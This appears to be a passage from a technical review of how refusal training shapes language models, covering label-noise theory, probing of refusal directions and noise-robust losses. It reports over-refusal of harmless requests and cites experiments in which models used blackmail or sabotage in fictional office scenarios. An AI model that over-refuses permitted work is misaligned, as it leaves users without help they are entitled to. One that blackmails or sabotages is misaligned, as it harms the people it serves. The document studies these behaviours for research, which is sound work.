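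Removing the safety data lowered the average capability score by 7.9 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 5.2 after preference training, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals made models less able. The Tülu 3 developers had found almost no change when they left out their three safety datasets. The drop isn't evidence that refusals improve capability, because the stricter filter probably removed useful examples along with the refusals, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the dataset's size.

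The gap more likely comes from training that rewards true statements over accurate reports of false ones. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 reward model, which scores response quality, on pairs of responses written from templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs about contested opinions and 78.6% of pairs about safety, but only 23.1% of pairs about false factual claims. With real model outputs, it showed no significant preference on safety subjects.

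They then repeated only the preference training of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a claim the model rejected. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points in a test without a system prompt. The new pairs taught the model to prefer one answer over another, so the improvement did not depend on correcting refusals. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

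## Refusal as a learned rule

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 75%. Refusals were 4.8% of the data, so models that had learned them as random errors would have refused about 4.8% of requests on any subject when sampled.

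Results like these support a rival to the label-noise account. On the rival view, refusal targets carry consistent information about when to decline, and the model forms a *learned refusal rule*, a general mapping from features of a request to the decision to refuse. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly suggests that refusals were especially effective safety examples in its experiments because they may give the model a clear signal that helps it recognise harmful intent.

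Fine-tuning strongly favors such a rule because the rule lowers the loss. On a dataset like Lu and colleagues', a model that refuses every request at the same rate has an average decision loss of at least about 0.19, while one that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones can get close to zero. Pretraining has probably already supplied features that distinguish the two, which would explain why 1,000 examples are enough.

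### The two views can describe the same data

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the training data pairs request $x$ with a refusal. For a strict rule, $g(x)$ is 1 for requests to decline and 0 for all others. Now take *answer* as the clean target for every request, and suppose that an error turns the answer into a refusal with probability

$$T_{\text{answer, refuse}}(x) = g(x).$$

Since the correct decision is always to answer, the chance of finding a refusal at $x$ is

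$$P(\widetilde{Y}=\text{refuse}\mid x) = 1\cdot T_{\text{answer, refuse}}(x) + 0\cdot T_{\text{refuse, refuse}}(x) = g(x).$$

The rule and the noise therefore produce the same distribution of requests and recorded decisions. Any given dataset is as likely under one as under the other, and a training method that uses only the dataset gives the same model in both cases. Conversely, any noise added to an always-answer target is itself a rule, though possibly a random one. Training on the data and testing the result cannot provide evidence for one description over the other.

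The same method works for any clean target. If $c(x)$ is 1 where the model should refuse and 0 where it should answer, noise with flip probability $|g(x)-c(x)|$ reproduces the data exactly. Suppose a dataset contains refusals of every request to blow up a house and of 30% of questions about killing weeds. If the model should answer everything, the error rates are 100% for the house requests and 30% for the weed questions. If it should refuse only the house requests, the rates are 0% and 30%. Even an absurd policy of refusing only the weed questions fits the data perfectly, with error rates of 100% and 70%.

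This proof follows from elementary probability and agrees with existing theory, but it is not a published result about refusals. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies errors whose rate depends on both the input and its label. It concludes that noisy samples alone are not enough to learn from without strong assumptions, because the worst-case excess error is proportional to the average noise rate. If the clean target is always to answer, that rate is the share of refusals in the data. A model that follows the refusal rule perfectly is then wrong on exactly the requests it has learned to refuse.

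### Restricting the noise

The noise account makes predictions only once someone specifies the clean target and restricts the form of the errors. The strictest common restriction is class-conditional noise. If the clean target is to always answer, this restriction forces $g(x)$ to be the same for every request, which is inconsistent with a dataset in which nearly all harmful requests and hardly any others are refused. If the clean target is the developer's policy instead, $g(x)$ can take two values, one for all harmless requests and one for all harmful ones. A developer could test this by checking whether harmless requests that look harmful are refused as often as questions about geography.

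A looser limit is that fewer than half of the labels are wrong for any kind of request, so the more common recorded decision is the correct one. Training data nearly always pairs harmful requests with refusals, so under this limit refusing them is correct. A refusal can count as an error only where answers to the same kind of request outnumber refusals. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a related result under mild assumptions. If the error rate depends only on the input, then given enough noisy data, a method that finds the best classifier for that data also finds the best one for the clean data.

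*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) argues that disputed requests remain a problem even when the noise is class-conditional. As in the earlier example of divided annotators, a few errors in one direction can change which decision is recorded more often, so one must know the error rates to infer the better decision from the labels.

Collecting more labels for each request can help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) models the recorded labels as a mixture and shows that $C$ classes require at least $2C-1$ noisy labels per example, which means three for a choice between answering and refusing. Fine-tuning sets usually have one response per request. The paper takes the missing labels from an example's nearest neighbours, so the method again depends on which requests count as similar. Asking the same overcautious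 teacher model three times would not help much, since it would probably make the same mistake each time.

### Five tests

We take the developer's policy as the clean target and call refusals *scattered errors* if answers to similar requests outnumber them. The tests below check whether a given set of refusals acts like scattered errors or teaches the model a rule. The predictions are inferences from these two views.

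| Test | Scattered errors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| New requests like the refused ones | Mostly answered | Mostly refused |
| Paraphrases of a refused training request | Mostly answered, even if the model memorised the original | Mostly refused |
| Ten times as many ordinary examples, same refusals | Refusals become rarer | Little change |
| Order of learning | Late, one refusal at a time | Early, many refusals together |
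| Removing refusals that contradict similar examples | Most wrong refusals disappear | Little change on requests the rule covers |

Researchers have tested transfer to new requests most thoroughly, and the results are strong evidence that models learn refusal as a rule. Lu and colleagues' models refused harmful prompts that were not in their training data, as did the models trained on WildJailbreak and on Bianchi and colleagues' examples.

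Transfer does not show which rule a model has learned, or whether the refusals alone taught it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that what a model learns from fine-tuning can depend greatly on its earlier training. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents about a model's intended values. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

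The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, so they could not determine which one the model would learn. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A thousand refusals of violent requests fit the rule "decline to help people hurt others", but they may fit "decline when the request mentions killing" almost as well.

The paraphrase test still needs a direct experiment. Xue and colleagues' rewrites came close, but they turned harmful requests into harmless ones, which changed the meaning as well as the words. A proper test would use requests refused in the training data, some correctly and some by mistake, along with ten rewordings of each that keep its meaning. If a model refuses the original but answers most of the rewordings, it has probably memorised that example.

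There is also no clean result on whether the share or the number of refusals in the training data matters. Bianchi and colleagues, like Kim and Kim, added refusals to a fixed set of ordinary examples, which raises both. An experiment could instead keep 1,000 refusals and increase the ordinary examples from 20,000 to 200,000, so that the share falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. If refusals act like random label errors, sampled refusals should drop about tenfold for every kind of request. If the model has learned a rule, it should keep refusing harmful requests, provided the extra data contains few answers to similar ones. The finding that backdoors need a nearly constant number of examples makes the second outcome plausible, but a backdoor's trigger is much easier to detect than harmful intent.

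Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of refusal for three prompts while they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. For an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. That is twice the share of refusals in the training data, so the model had not simply learned the average rate. It seems to have learned to refuse broadly at first, rather than memorising isolated errors late in training. But the evidence comes from only one prompt of each kind, and the measure adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals.

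Lu and colleagues explain the spread of refusals by the similarity of gradients. Training on a refusal of request $x$ changes the probability of refusing another request $x'$ roughly in proportion to how similarly the two depend on the model's parameters:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

In their measurements, this similarity was high between harmful requests and look-alike requests, and it stayed fairly stable throughout training. That explains why refusals of the two rise together. But this result does not favour either view, because a mistaken refusal spreads to similar requests just as a correct one does.

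The closest experiment to the last test is CRaFT's filtering of conflicting questions, which had mixed effects on refusals. It is weak evidence about the effect of removing only the inconsistent safety refusals, because CRaFT concerns knowledge refusals and also removed answered questions.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

If a model has learned a general rule for refusing, its internal activations may share a pattern across different refusals. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in each model's activations. Erasing that direction stopped a model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

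A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), compared eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The categories had distinct directions, but adding any of these directions increased correct and mistaken refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

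*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) used more closely matched requests, arranged in 213 groups of four requests each. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for ...?" might appear with an invented target, which calls for a knowledge refusal, and with a real but sensitive one, which calls for a safety refusal. Each of these is paired with a control that has nearly the same wording but that the model should answer. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models and versions of them with further refusal training.

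For each kind of refusal, the paper computes a direction by subtracting the activations for the control from those for the refused request and averaging the differences. The safety and knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, so the two kinds of refusal share a large component. The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their common direction, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine similarity. For two directions with cosine similarity $c$, the projection onto the line halfway between them is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

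A transfer test is more informative. The researchers trained simple classifiers on one kind of refusal to tell refused requests from their controls, then tested them on the other kind. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on safety requests | Tested on knowledge requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
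| Knowledge refusals | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

The safety classifier worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, while the knowledge classifier barely worked on safety refusals. The researchers infer that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal and later layers specify the reason. The knowledge classifier may also have relied on a simpler cue, such as an invented name, which would not help with safety requests.

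This is good evidence that refusals share something general, but it is less clear that what they share is a rule about requests. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. When they translated the common direction into vocabulary, it favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Part of what they found could therefore be preparation to write an apology. They also kept only groups on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which removed 56 of 269 groups and left no mistaken refusals.

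### The same refusals in a different order

To make the refusal-trained versions, the researchers used CRaFT's method for knowledge refusals and a dataset called FalseReject for safety refusals. They tried each set alone, both in sequence, and both shuffled together. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Further training | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
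| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| Both shuffled together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 16.0 |

The last three rows use the same two datasets, yet the GSM8K score ranges from 35.3 to 66.6. In Qwen and Gemma, putting safety first also gave lower scores than putting knowledge first, by about nine points on MMLU.

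The paper suggests that safety training broadly suppresses answers when training on knowledge refusals follows it, but the last stage may matter more. Knowledge training alone cut Llama's GSM8K score by 23 points and more than doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. The score recovered fully when knowledge training was followed by training on FalseReject, safety data designed to reduce needless refusals. This data is unlikely to have retaught arithmetic, so much of the earlier loss was probably suppressed ability. The results do not include refusal rates on GSM8K, so they don't show how many of the lost points were refusals.

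### Recognising harm and acting on it

A refusal rule has to detect a feature of the request, such as harmful intent, and turn it into a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the refusal step can weaken while the detection step survives.

Fine-tuning eight chat models on ordinary data, such as Alpaca instructions or school mathematics, produced 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K.

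Before the fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. One set of probes used the activations at the last token of the request, and the other used those at the last token before the answer, which comes slightly later because chat models place a few formatting tokens in between.

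At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, they kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in versions where it had not. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

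Some of the change at the later position is unrelated to harm, because a probe for request length also lost separation there. It kept 58% of its separation where refusal had weakened and 72% where it had not. But the harmfulness probe's separation tracked the loss of refusal much more closely.

This suggests that refusal targets mainly teach a model to connect a distinction it already makes with the decision to decline. The Alpaca examples contained no general permission to help with crimes, yet training on them weakened that connection. The study does not test this explanation directly, because it removed refusals instead of adding them, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

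In the original models, the probe just before the answer flagged as harmful 47% to 83% of harmless requests that were written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. This could mean that over-refusal often happens when a model recognises a request as harmless but still leans towards refusing it. However, the end-of-request probe also flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, so its threshold was too strict for those requests. Its near-perfect results elsewhere depended partly on the harmful and harmless requests coming from different datasets.

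### A coherent rule can be a mistake

Evidence that a model has learned a rule does not show that the refusals were correct. Suppose a developer's policy permits answering questions about medicine doses, but the teacher model declines all of them. The new training set then has 500 refusals of such questions, all of them labelling errors, and perhaps 20 answers from other sources. A student model would probably refuse new questions about doses, refuse paraphrases of the old ones, and go on refusing after the developer added more ordinary data. All three behaviours would be evidence that it had learned a rule, even though the rule contradicts the developer's policy.

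Removing inconsistent examples would make the problem worse, because the 20 correct answers are the ones that disagree with their neighbours. In label-noise theory, the relative signal strength for these questions is zero. The refusals are noise because they depart from the policy, but the model can still learn a rule from them.

A model can learn a wrong rule even when each label is correct. Classifiers that detect harmful responses are trained on data in which refusals are almost never labeled harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that these classifiers could change their label from harmful to harmless when a response began with a stock refusal.

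Joad and colleagues found that many types of refusal share a core of internal features, whether the reason is danger, missing information or something else. Those features can be used to detect that a model is about to refuse, but not to determine whether it should, because that depends on a policy outside the model.

### Training on a written policy

One remedy is to teach the model the policy itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models otherwise have to reverse-engineer the intended behaviour from labelled examples, which uses data inefficiently and produces poor decision boundaries. OpenAI generated training responses with the policy in the prompt, then removed the policy before training, as Reflection AI later did. This trains the model to recall and apply the policy. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

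OpenAI reports that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. It also reports good generalisation to situations unlike the training data. A written policy can help because it supplies information that the labels lack. For example, it can include a rule that questions about doses are allowed, which a model could not learn from any number of mistaken refusals.

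Explanations seem to matter even when the policy is not shown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from using blackmail or sabotage in fictional office scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar opportunities only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the same decision in both sets, so the examples without explanations must have taught a narrower rule than the researchers intended.

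A dataset in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as one 28 times its size made of scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about its principles may memorise them without acting on them.

In similar scenarios, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on policy-based reasoning alone reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 48%, while combining it with their documents about intended values reduced misbehaviour to 5%. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-32B (14% without the documents and 7% with them), and it disappeared with enough fine-tuning data. Both studies concern an agent's own misconduct, and responses to users' harmful requests may not follow the same pattern.

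Tests on refusals are less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models. A simple classifier, given the activations at the first reasoning token, could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. For at least 70% of prompts, turning reasoning on did not change whether the model usually refused. Where it did, each model improved on either harmful or harmless requests, never on both. Deciding early is fine when a request is clear, but Ri and colleagues had chosen difficult harmful prompts.

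They also tested several kinds of safety training, including STAR-1, the dataset of reasoning about written policies. Training on STAR-1 reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7% while its refusals of harmless ones fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. Neither model improved on both measures. OpenAI's better results may be partly due to its larger models and its reinforcement learning, since STAR-1 has only about 1,000 examples.

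A model's decision can also contradict its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which studies safety-screening models, distinguishes *under-enforcement*, where the rationale identifies a violation but the verdict is "safe", from *over-enforcement*, where the rationale supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe". A chatbot that over-enforced would correctly explain why a question about weeds is harmless and then refuse to answer it.

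A model may also apply a written policy inconsistently. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained smaller models on policy-based reasoning from larger ones and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In many cases where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses were closer to what the smaller model would have written before training, which suggests that it kept its old behaviour alongside the new rule.

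This training could also weaken the student's general abilities. When the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests, which included school mathematics. Larger teachers caused smaller losses. All the teachers worked from the same requests and policies, so the size of the loss depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning the student learned to imitate.

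## Noise-robust losses and sample selection

A developer who suspects that some refusals in a dataset are mistakes could keep the dataset and change how the model learns from it. Researchers have designed many methods for training on mislabeled data, mostly for image classification. Their value for refusals depends on how they treat mistaken refusals scattered at random, mistaken refusals clustered on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and correct refusals of rare harmful requests.

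### Forward correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes *forward correction*, which assumes that the developer knows the transition matrix. During training, the model predicts the correct label, the matrix converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares the result with the data. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses the model's own prediction.

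Suppose accidents turn answers into refusals at rate $r$ and never do the reverse. If the model refuses a request with probability $u$, the predicted rate of recorded refusals is

$$u + (1-u)\,r = r + (1-r)\,u.$$

Let $g$ be the actual share of refusals among the recorded decisions on requests of this kind. The loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals $g$, which gives

$$u = \frac{g-r}{1-r},$$

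or zero if $g$ is below $r$. At $r = 0.03$, recorded rates of 3%, 80% and 100% become 0%, 79% and 100%. The correction removes random refusals and keeps consistent ones, but it hardly helps with the question about weeds if 80% of similar requests have refusals.

Forward correction also seldom changes which decision is more likely. The corrected model favours refusing when $g$ is above $(1+r)/2$, which is 51.5% when $r$ is 3%, instead of 50%. That small shift can matter for disputed requests. In the earlier example, accidental refusals at a rate of 10% raised the recorded share of refusals from 45% to 50.5%, and forward correction would recover the 45%.

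Setting $r$ higher to handle look-alike requests would be dangerous. In the invented dataset with 600 refusals, 80% of violent-sounding requests have refusals. With $r = 0.8$, a learner that detects only the wording would answer all of them, including 400 harmful ones. A separate rate for each request would avoid this, but a developer who knew those rates would already know which refusals to distrust.

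Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from "perfect examples", inputs whose correct label is certain. A question about the capital of France certainly deserves an answer, so the refusal rate that an uncorrected model predicts for it estimates $r$. De Juan and colleagues point out that one bad prediction can spoil such an estimate, so they instead count the recorded labels in a group of inputs that very probably share a correct label. Both methods would measure $r$ on easy requests, where mistaken refusals are probably rarest. They also assume class-conditional noise, and Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that little was known about noise that depends on the input.

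Forward correction has a further problem when each request appears only once. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, show that it has no effect on a network that can memorise its whole training set, provided that each label is more likely to be recorded correctly than as any other label. The corrected loss is still lowest at $u = 1$ for a recorded refusal and at $u = 0$ for a recorded answer, so a model that fits every example separately reaches the same solution as it would with ordinary training.

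Forward correction also needs a short list of labels, which fine-tuning data without special refusal tokens doesn't provide.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's own method doesn't require a transition matrix. It changes how much each example counts, because cross-entropy gives the most weight to targets that the model considers improbable, and wrong labels are often among them. Their loss on a target with probability $p$ is

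$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

Here $q$ is a setting that the developer chooses, not the refusal probability it stood for earlier. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is $1-p$, which is proportional to the mean absolute error, a loss that earlier work had proved robust to uniform label noise. The derivative is

$$\frac{dL_q}{dp} = -p^{\,q-1} = p^q \times \left(-\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

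The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, so the new loss multiplies each target token's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$. At $q = 0.7$, a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.04, and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.62.

The low weight on improbable targets slows learning. Zhang and Sabuncu trained image classifiers with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Classifiers trained with mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while those trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Zhang and Sabuncu recommend values of $q$ between 0 and 1 as a compromise between the two losses.

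How much this would slow the learning of refusals depends on the starting model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the total probability of 22 refusal openings in five models. It was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the safety-trained versions and between 0.03 and 0.07 after harmful fine-tuning. At $q = 0.7$, those probabilities would give weights of 0.63 to 0.94 for the safety-trained versions and 0.09 to 0.16 for the harmfully fine-tuned ones. The weight for any single opening would be lower, because it has only part of the total probability.

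A toy model with one adjustable score gives a rough idea of the delay. If every example is a refusal with the same opening token, raising that token's probability from 1% to 50% takes about seven times as many small steps at $q = 0.7$ as with cross-entropy, and about 19 times as many at $q = 1$. A developer who trains for a fixed three passes could therefore produce a model that has barely learned its rare but correct refusals.

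With enough training, however, the consistent refusals would survive. Treat the decision as a single token again, and let $g$ be the recorded refusal share. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \left(\frac{g}{1-g}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

If every request of a rare harmful kind has a refusal, $g$ and the best $u$ are both 1, however few examples there are. The table compares the refusal rates that minimise each loss, with $r = 0.03$ for forward correction and $q = 0.7$ for generalised cross-entropy.

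| Recorded refusals | Cross-entropy | Forward correction | Generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Generalised cross-entropy moves the model towards the majority response to similar requests in the training data. This nearly eliminates scattered refusals, but if most of those responses are refusals, the model refuses a look-alike request almost every time. In this idealised case, a model trained with cross-entropy would refuse at the same rates when sampled at a temperature of 0.3, so a developer could get the same benefit without retraining.

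The effect is less desirable when the loss applies to ordinary tokens. Suppose 3% of the responses to requests for poems are refusals that open with "I'm", and the rest are answers split evenly among 48 other openings, at about 2% each. At $q = 0.7$, the loss-minimising probability of "I'm" rises from 3% to about 7%. At $q = 1$ it rises to 100%, because that loss puts all the probability on the most common token. Training with a noise-robust loss could therefore make a model refuse every request for a poem because of a few random refusals in the data. These figures are calculated from the loss function and, as far as is known, have not been tested on refusals.

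A truncated version of the loss ignores any target whose probability is below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. Because most targets start below the threshold, Zhang and Sabuncu train for a while before applying it. They then discard the improbable examples and repeat the process. Each round could discard a correct refusal that the model was slow to learn.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

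Two language-model papers from 2025 arrived at nearly the same loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aims to make fine-tuning behave more like reinforcement learning. Its method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's cross-entropy loss by the token's current probability and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, this loss has the same gradient as generalised cross-entropy at $q = 1$.

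In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) study the same family of losses as Zhang and Sabuncu, and also try exponents above 1. They argue that the best loss depends on how well the model already predicts the training responses. In their view, improbable tokens are mostly noise when the model predicts well, but are what it needs to learn when it predicts poorly.

The results support this. The mathematics row gives the average over five tests, and the last column is for a loss weighted by probability.

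| Task | Study | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) | Wu and colleagues | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Factual questions | Wu and colleagues | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Medical questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles (Qwen2.5-7B) | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Before training, the models gave the target tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. Wu and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly on hard or under-represented examples, because these start with low probabilities and so get little weight.

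Refusals could fall anywhere in this range, depending on the model. They resemble the mathematics examples if the model already refuses most harmful requests. If it has lost its safety training, the opening of a refusal is closer to the puzzles, although the rest of the sentence may be easy to predict after that. Measuring the average probability of the refusals before training, separately for the opening and the remainder, would show which case applies.

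The difference between a refusal's opening and the rest of it matters most for losses with a threshold. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tried applying cross-entropy only to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, which worked about as well for mathematics as weighting did. If a refusal's opening had a probability of 0.05, that loss would skip it and train only on the predictable words that follow, so the model would learn the wording of a refusal without becoming more likely to start one. *GFT* (2026) combines weighting with a threshold. It weights tokens below the threshold by their probability and gives all others full weight, so the opening would still count for only a twentieth as much as under cross-entropy.

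Wu and colleagues found that weighting whole responses instead hardly worked, although it would avoid treating the opening and the wording differently. The probability of a complete response is so small that multiplying by it leaves almost no training signal, and the model's average mathematics score stayed at 15.8.

### Selecting examples with a small loss

Another approach discards suspicious examples. Neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* explains in its review of earlier work. Examples with a small loss early in training are therefore more likely to be correct, and *small-loss selection* trains only on those.

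For a long response, the result depends on how the method adds up the loss. The numbers below are invented. The template refusal repeats a sentence the model has seen many times, and the specific refusal gives a reason tailored to the request.

| Response | Tokens | First token's probability | Each later token's probability | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template refusal | 20 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
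| Specific refusal | 60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary answer | 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 102.2 |

A filter that removes responses with an average loss above 0.6 would discard the specific refusal and keep the template, even if both were mistakes. It may therefore keep the more harmful of the two, since Kim and Kim found that stock openings caused more over-refusal than explanations did. Filtering by total loss would remove the ordinary answer first because it is long. A filter that used only the first token's loss would treat the two refusals alike, but it would also discard correct refusals with equally improbable openings.

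A filter that isolated the decision would still measure how predictable a refusal is rather than whether it is correct. In the earlier medicine-dose example, it would keep the consistent mistakes and discard the few correct answers. It would also treat a lone correct refusal to help with an unusual crime as an error.

### Stopping early and limiting the update

Early stopping also relies on the model learning the correct pattern first, so that a developer can end training before the model memorises the mistakes. Refusals may reverse that order. In the earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes rose in the early and middle parts of training. Stopping at that point would have preserved the over-refusal that later training reduced. Early stopping should work better against isolated refusals that the model can learn only by memorising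 the requests.

Low-rank updates such as LoRA limit how much a model can change, which might leave too little capacity to memorise individual errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study that found such methods more robust than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong. Its own comparison doesn't show this advantage. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA.

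A model can learn a consistent refusal rule through small updates, since Lu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 and Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only rank 1. A mistaken but consistent rule, such as refusing every question about doses, should be about as easy to learn. The better reason to use LoRA is that it can protect mathematical ability while the model learns to refuse.

### Checking examples against a model's answers

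*ROBUSTFT* (Luo, Luo et al., 2024) uses the model itself to find errors. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker compares both answers with the recorded one and marks the example as suspect if they disagree. The model then answers each suspect question again, with similar trusted examples in the prompt, and a reviewer combines this answer with the reasoned one. Finally, the method trains the model on the trusted examples and the half of the new labels in which the model is most confident.

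The researchers tested this with 30%, 50% and 70% of the training data corrupted, far more than the usual refusal share. These are the MMLU scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 65.3 before fine-tuning:

| Training | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| Model selects the examples itself | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

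All the fine-tuning used LoRA, so low-rank updates alone did not prevent the damage. RobustFT's scores are impressive but barely change as the noise increases, which suggests they depend more on what the model already knew than on the recorded labels. Asking the model to choose good examples, without the rest of the procedure, worked much worse.

RobustFT's reliance on the model's existing knowledge suits examination questions better than refusals. A model can often tell that a recorded chemistry answer is wrong, but it cannot tell from a request alone whether a particular developer permits questions about doses. If the starting model complies with harmful requests, RobustFT would mark correct refusals as suspect and might replace them with harmful answers. If the starting model already refuses too much, its own responses would confirm the mistaken refusals. Either way, the procedure would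 pull the new model towards the old model's policy.

*Token Cleaning* judges individual tokens instead of whole responses. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on part of the data, then scores each token in the rest by how much this lowered the loss on that token. It trains on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. One version repeats this on successive parts of the data, using the newest model as the reference each time.

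With Llama-3.2-3B, the average score over seven tests was 49.9 when training on every token, 49.4 on a random 60%, 52.0 with a fixed reference and 53.0 with the repeated version. The gain therefore came from the method's choice of tokens. The researchers had no way to estimate the share of noisy tokens, so they chose 60% by testing different values. According to their theory, repetition can reinforce early failures. Over four rounds, the TruthfulQA score rose from 45.5 to 51.1, while the MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2.

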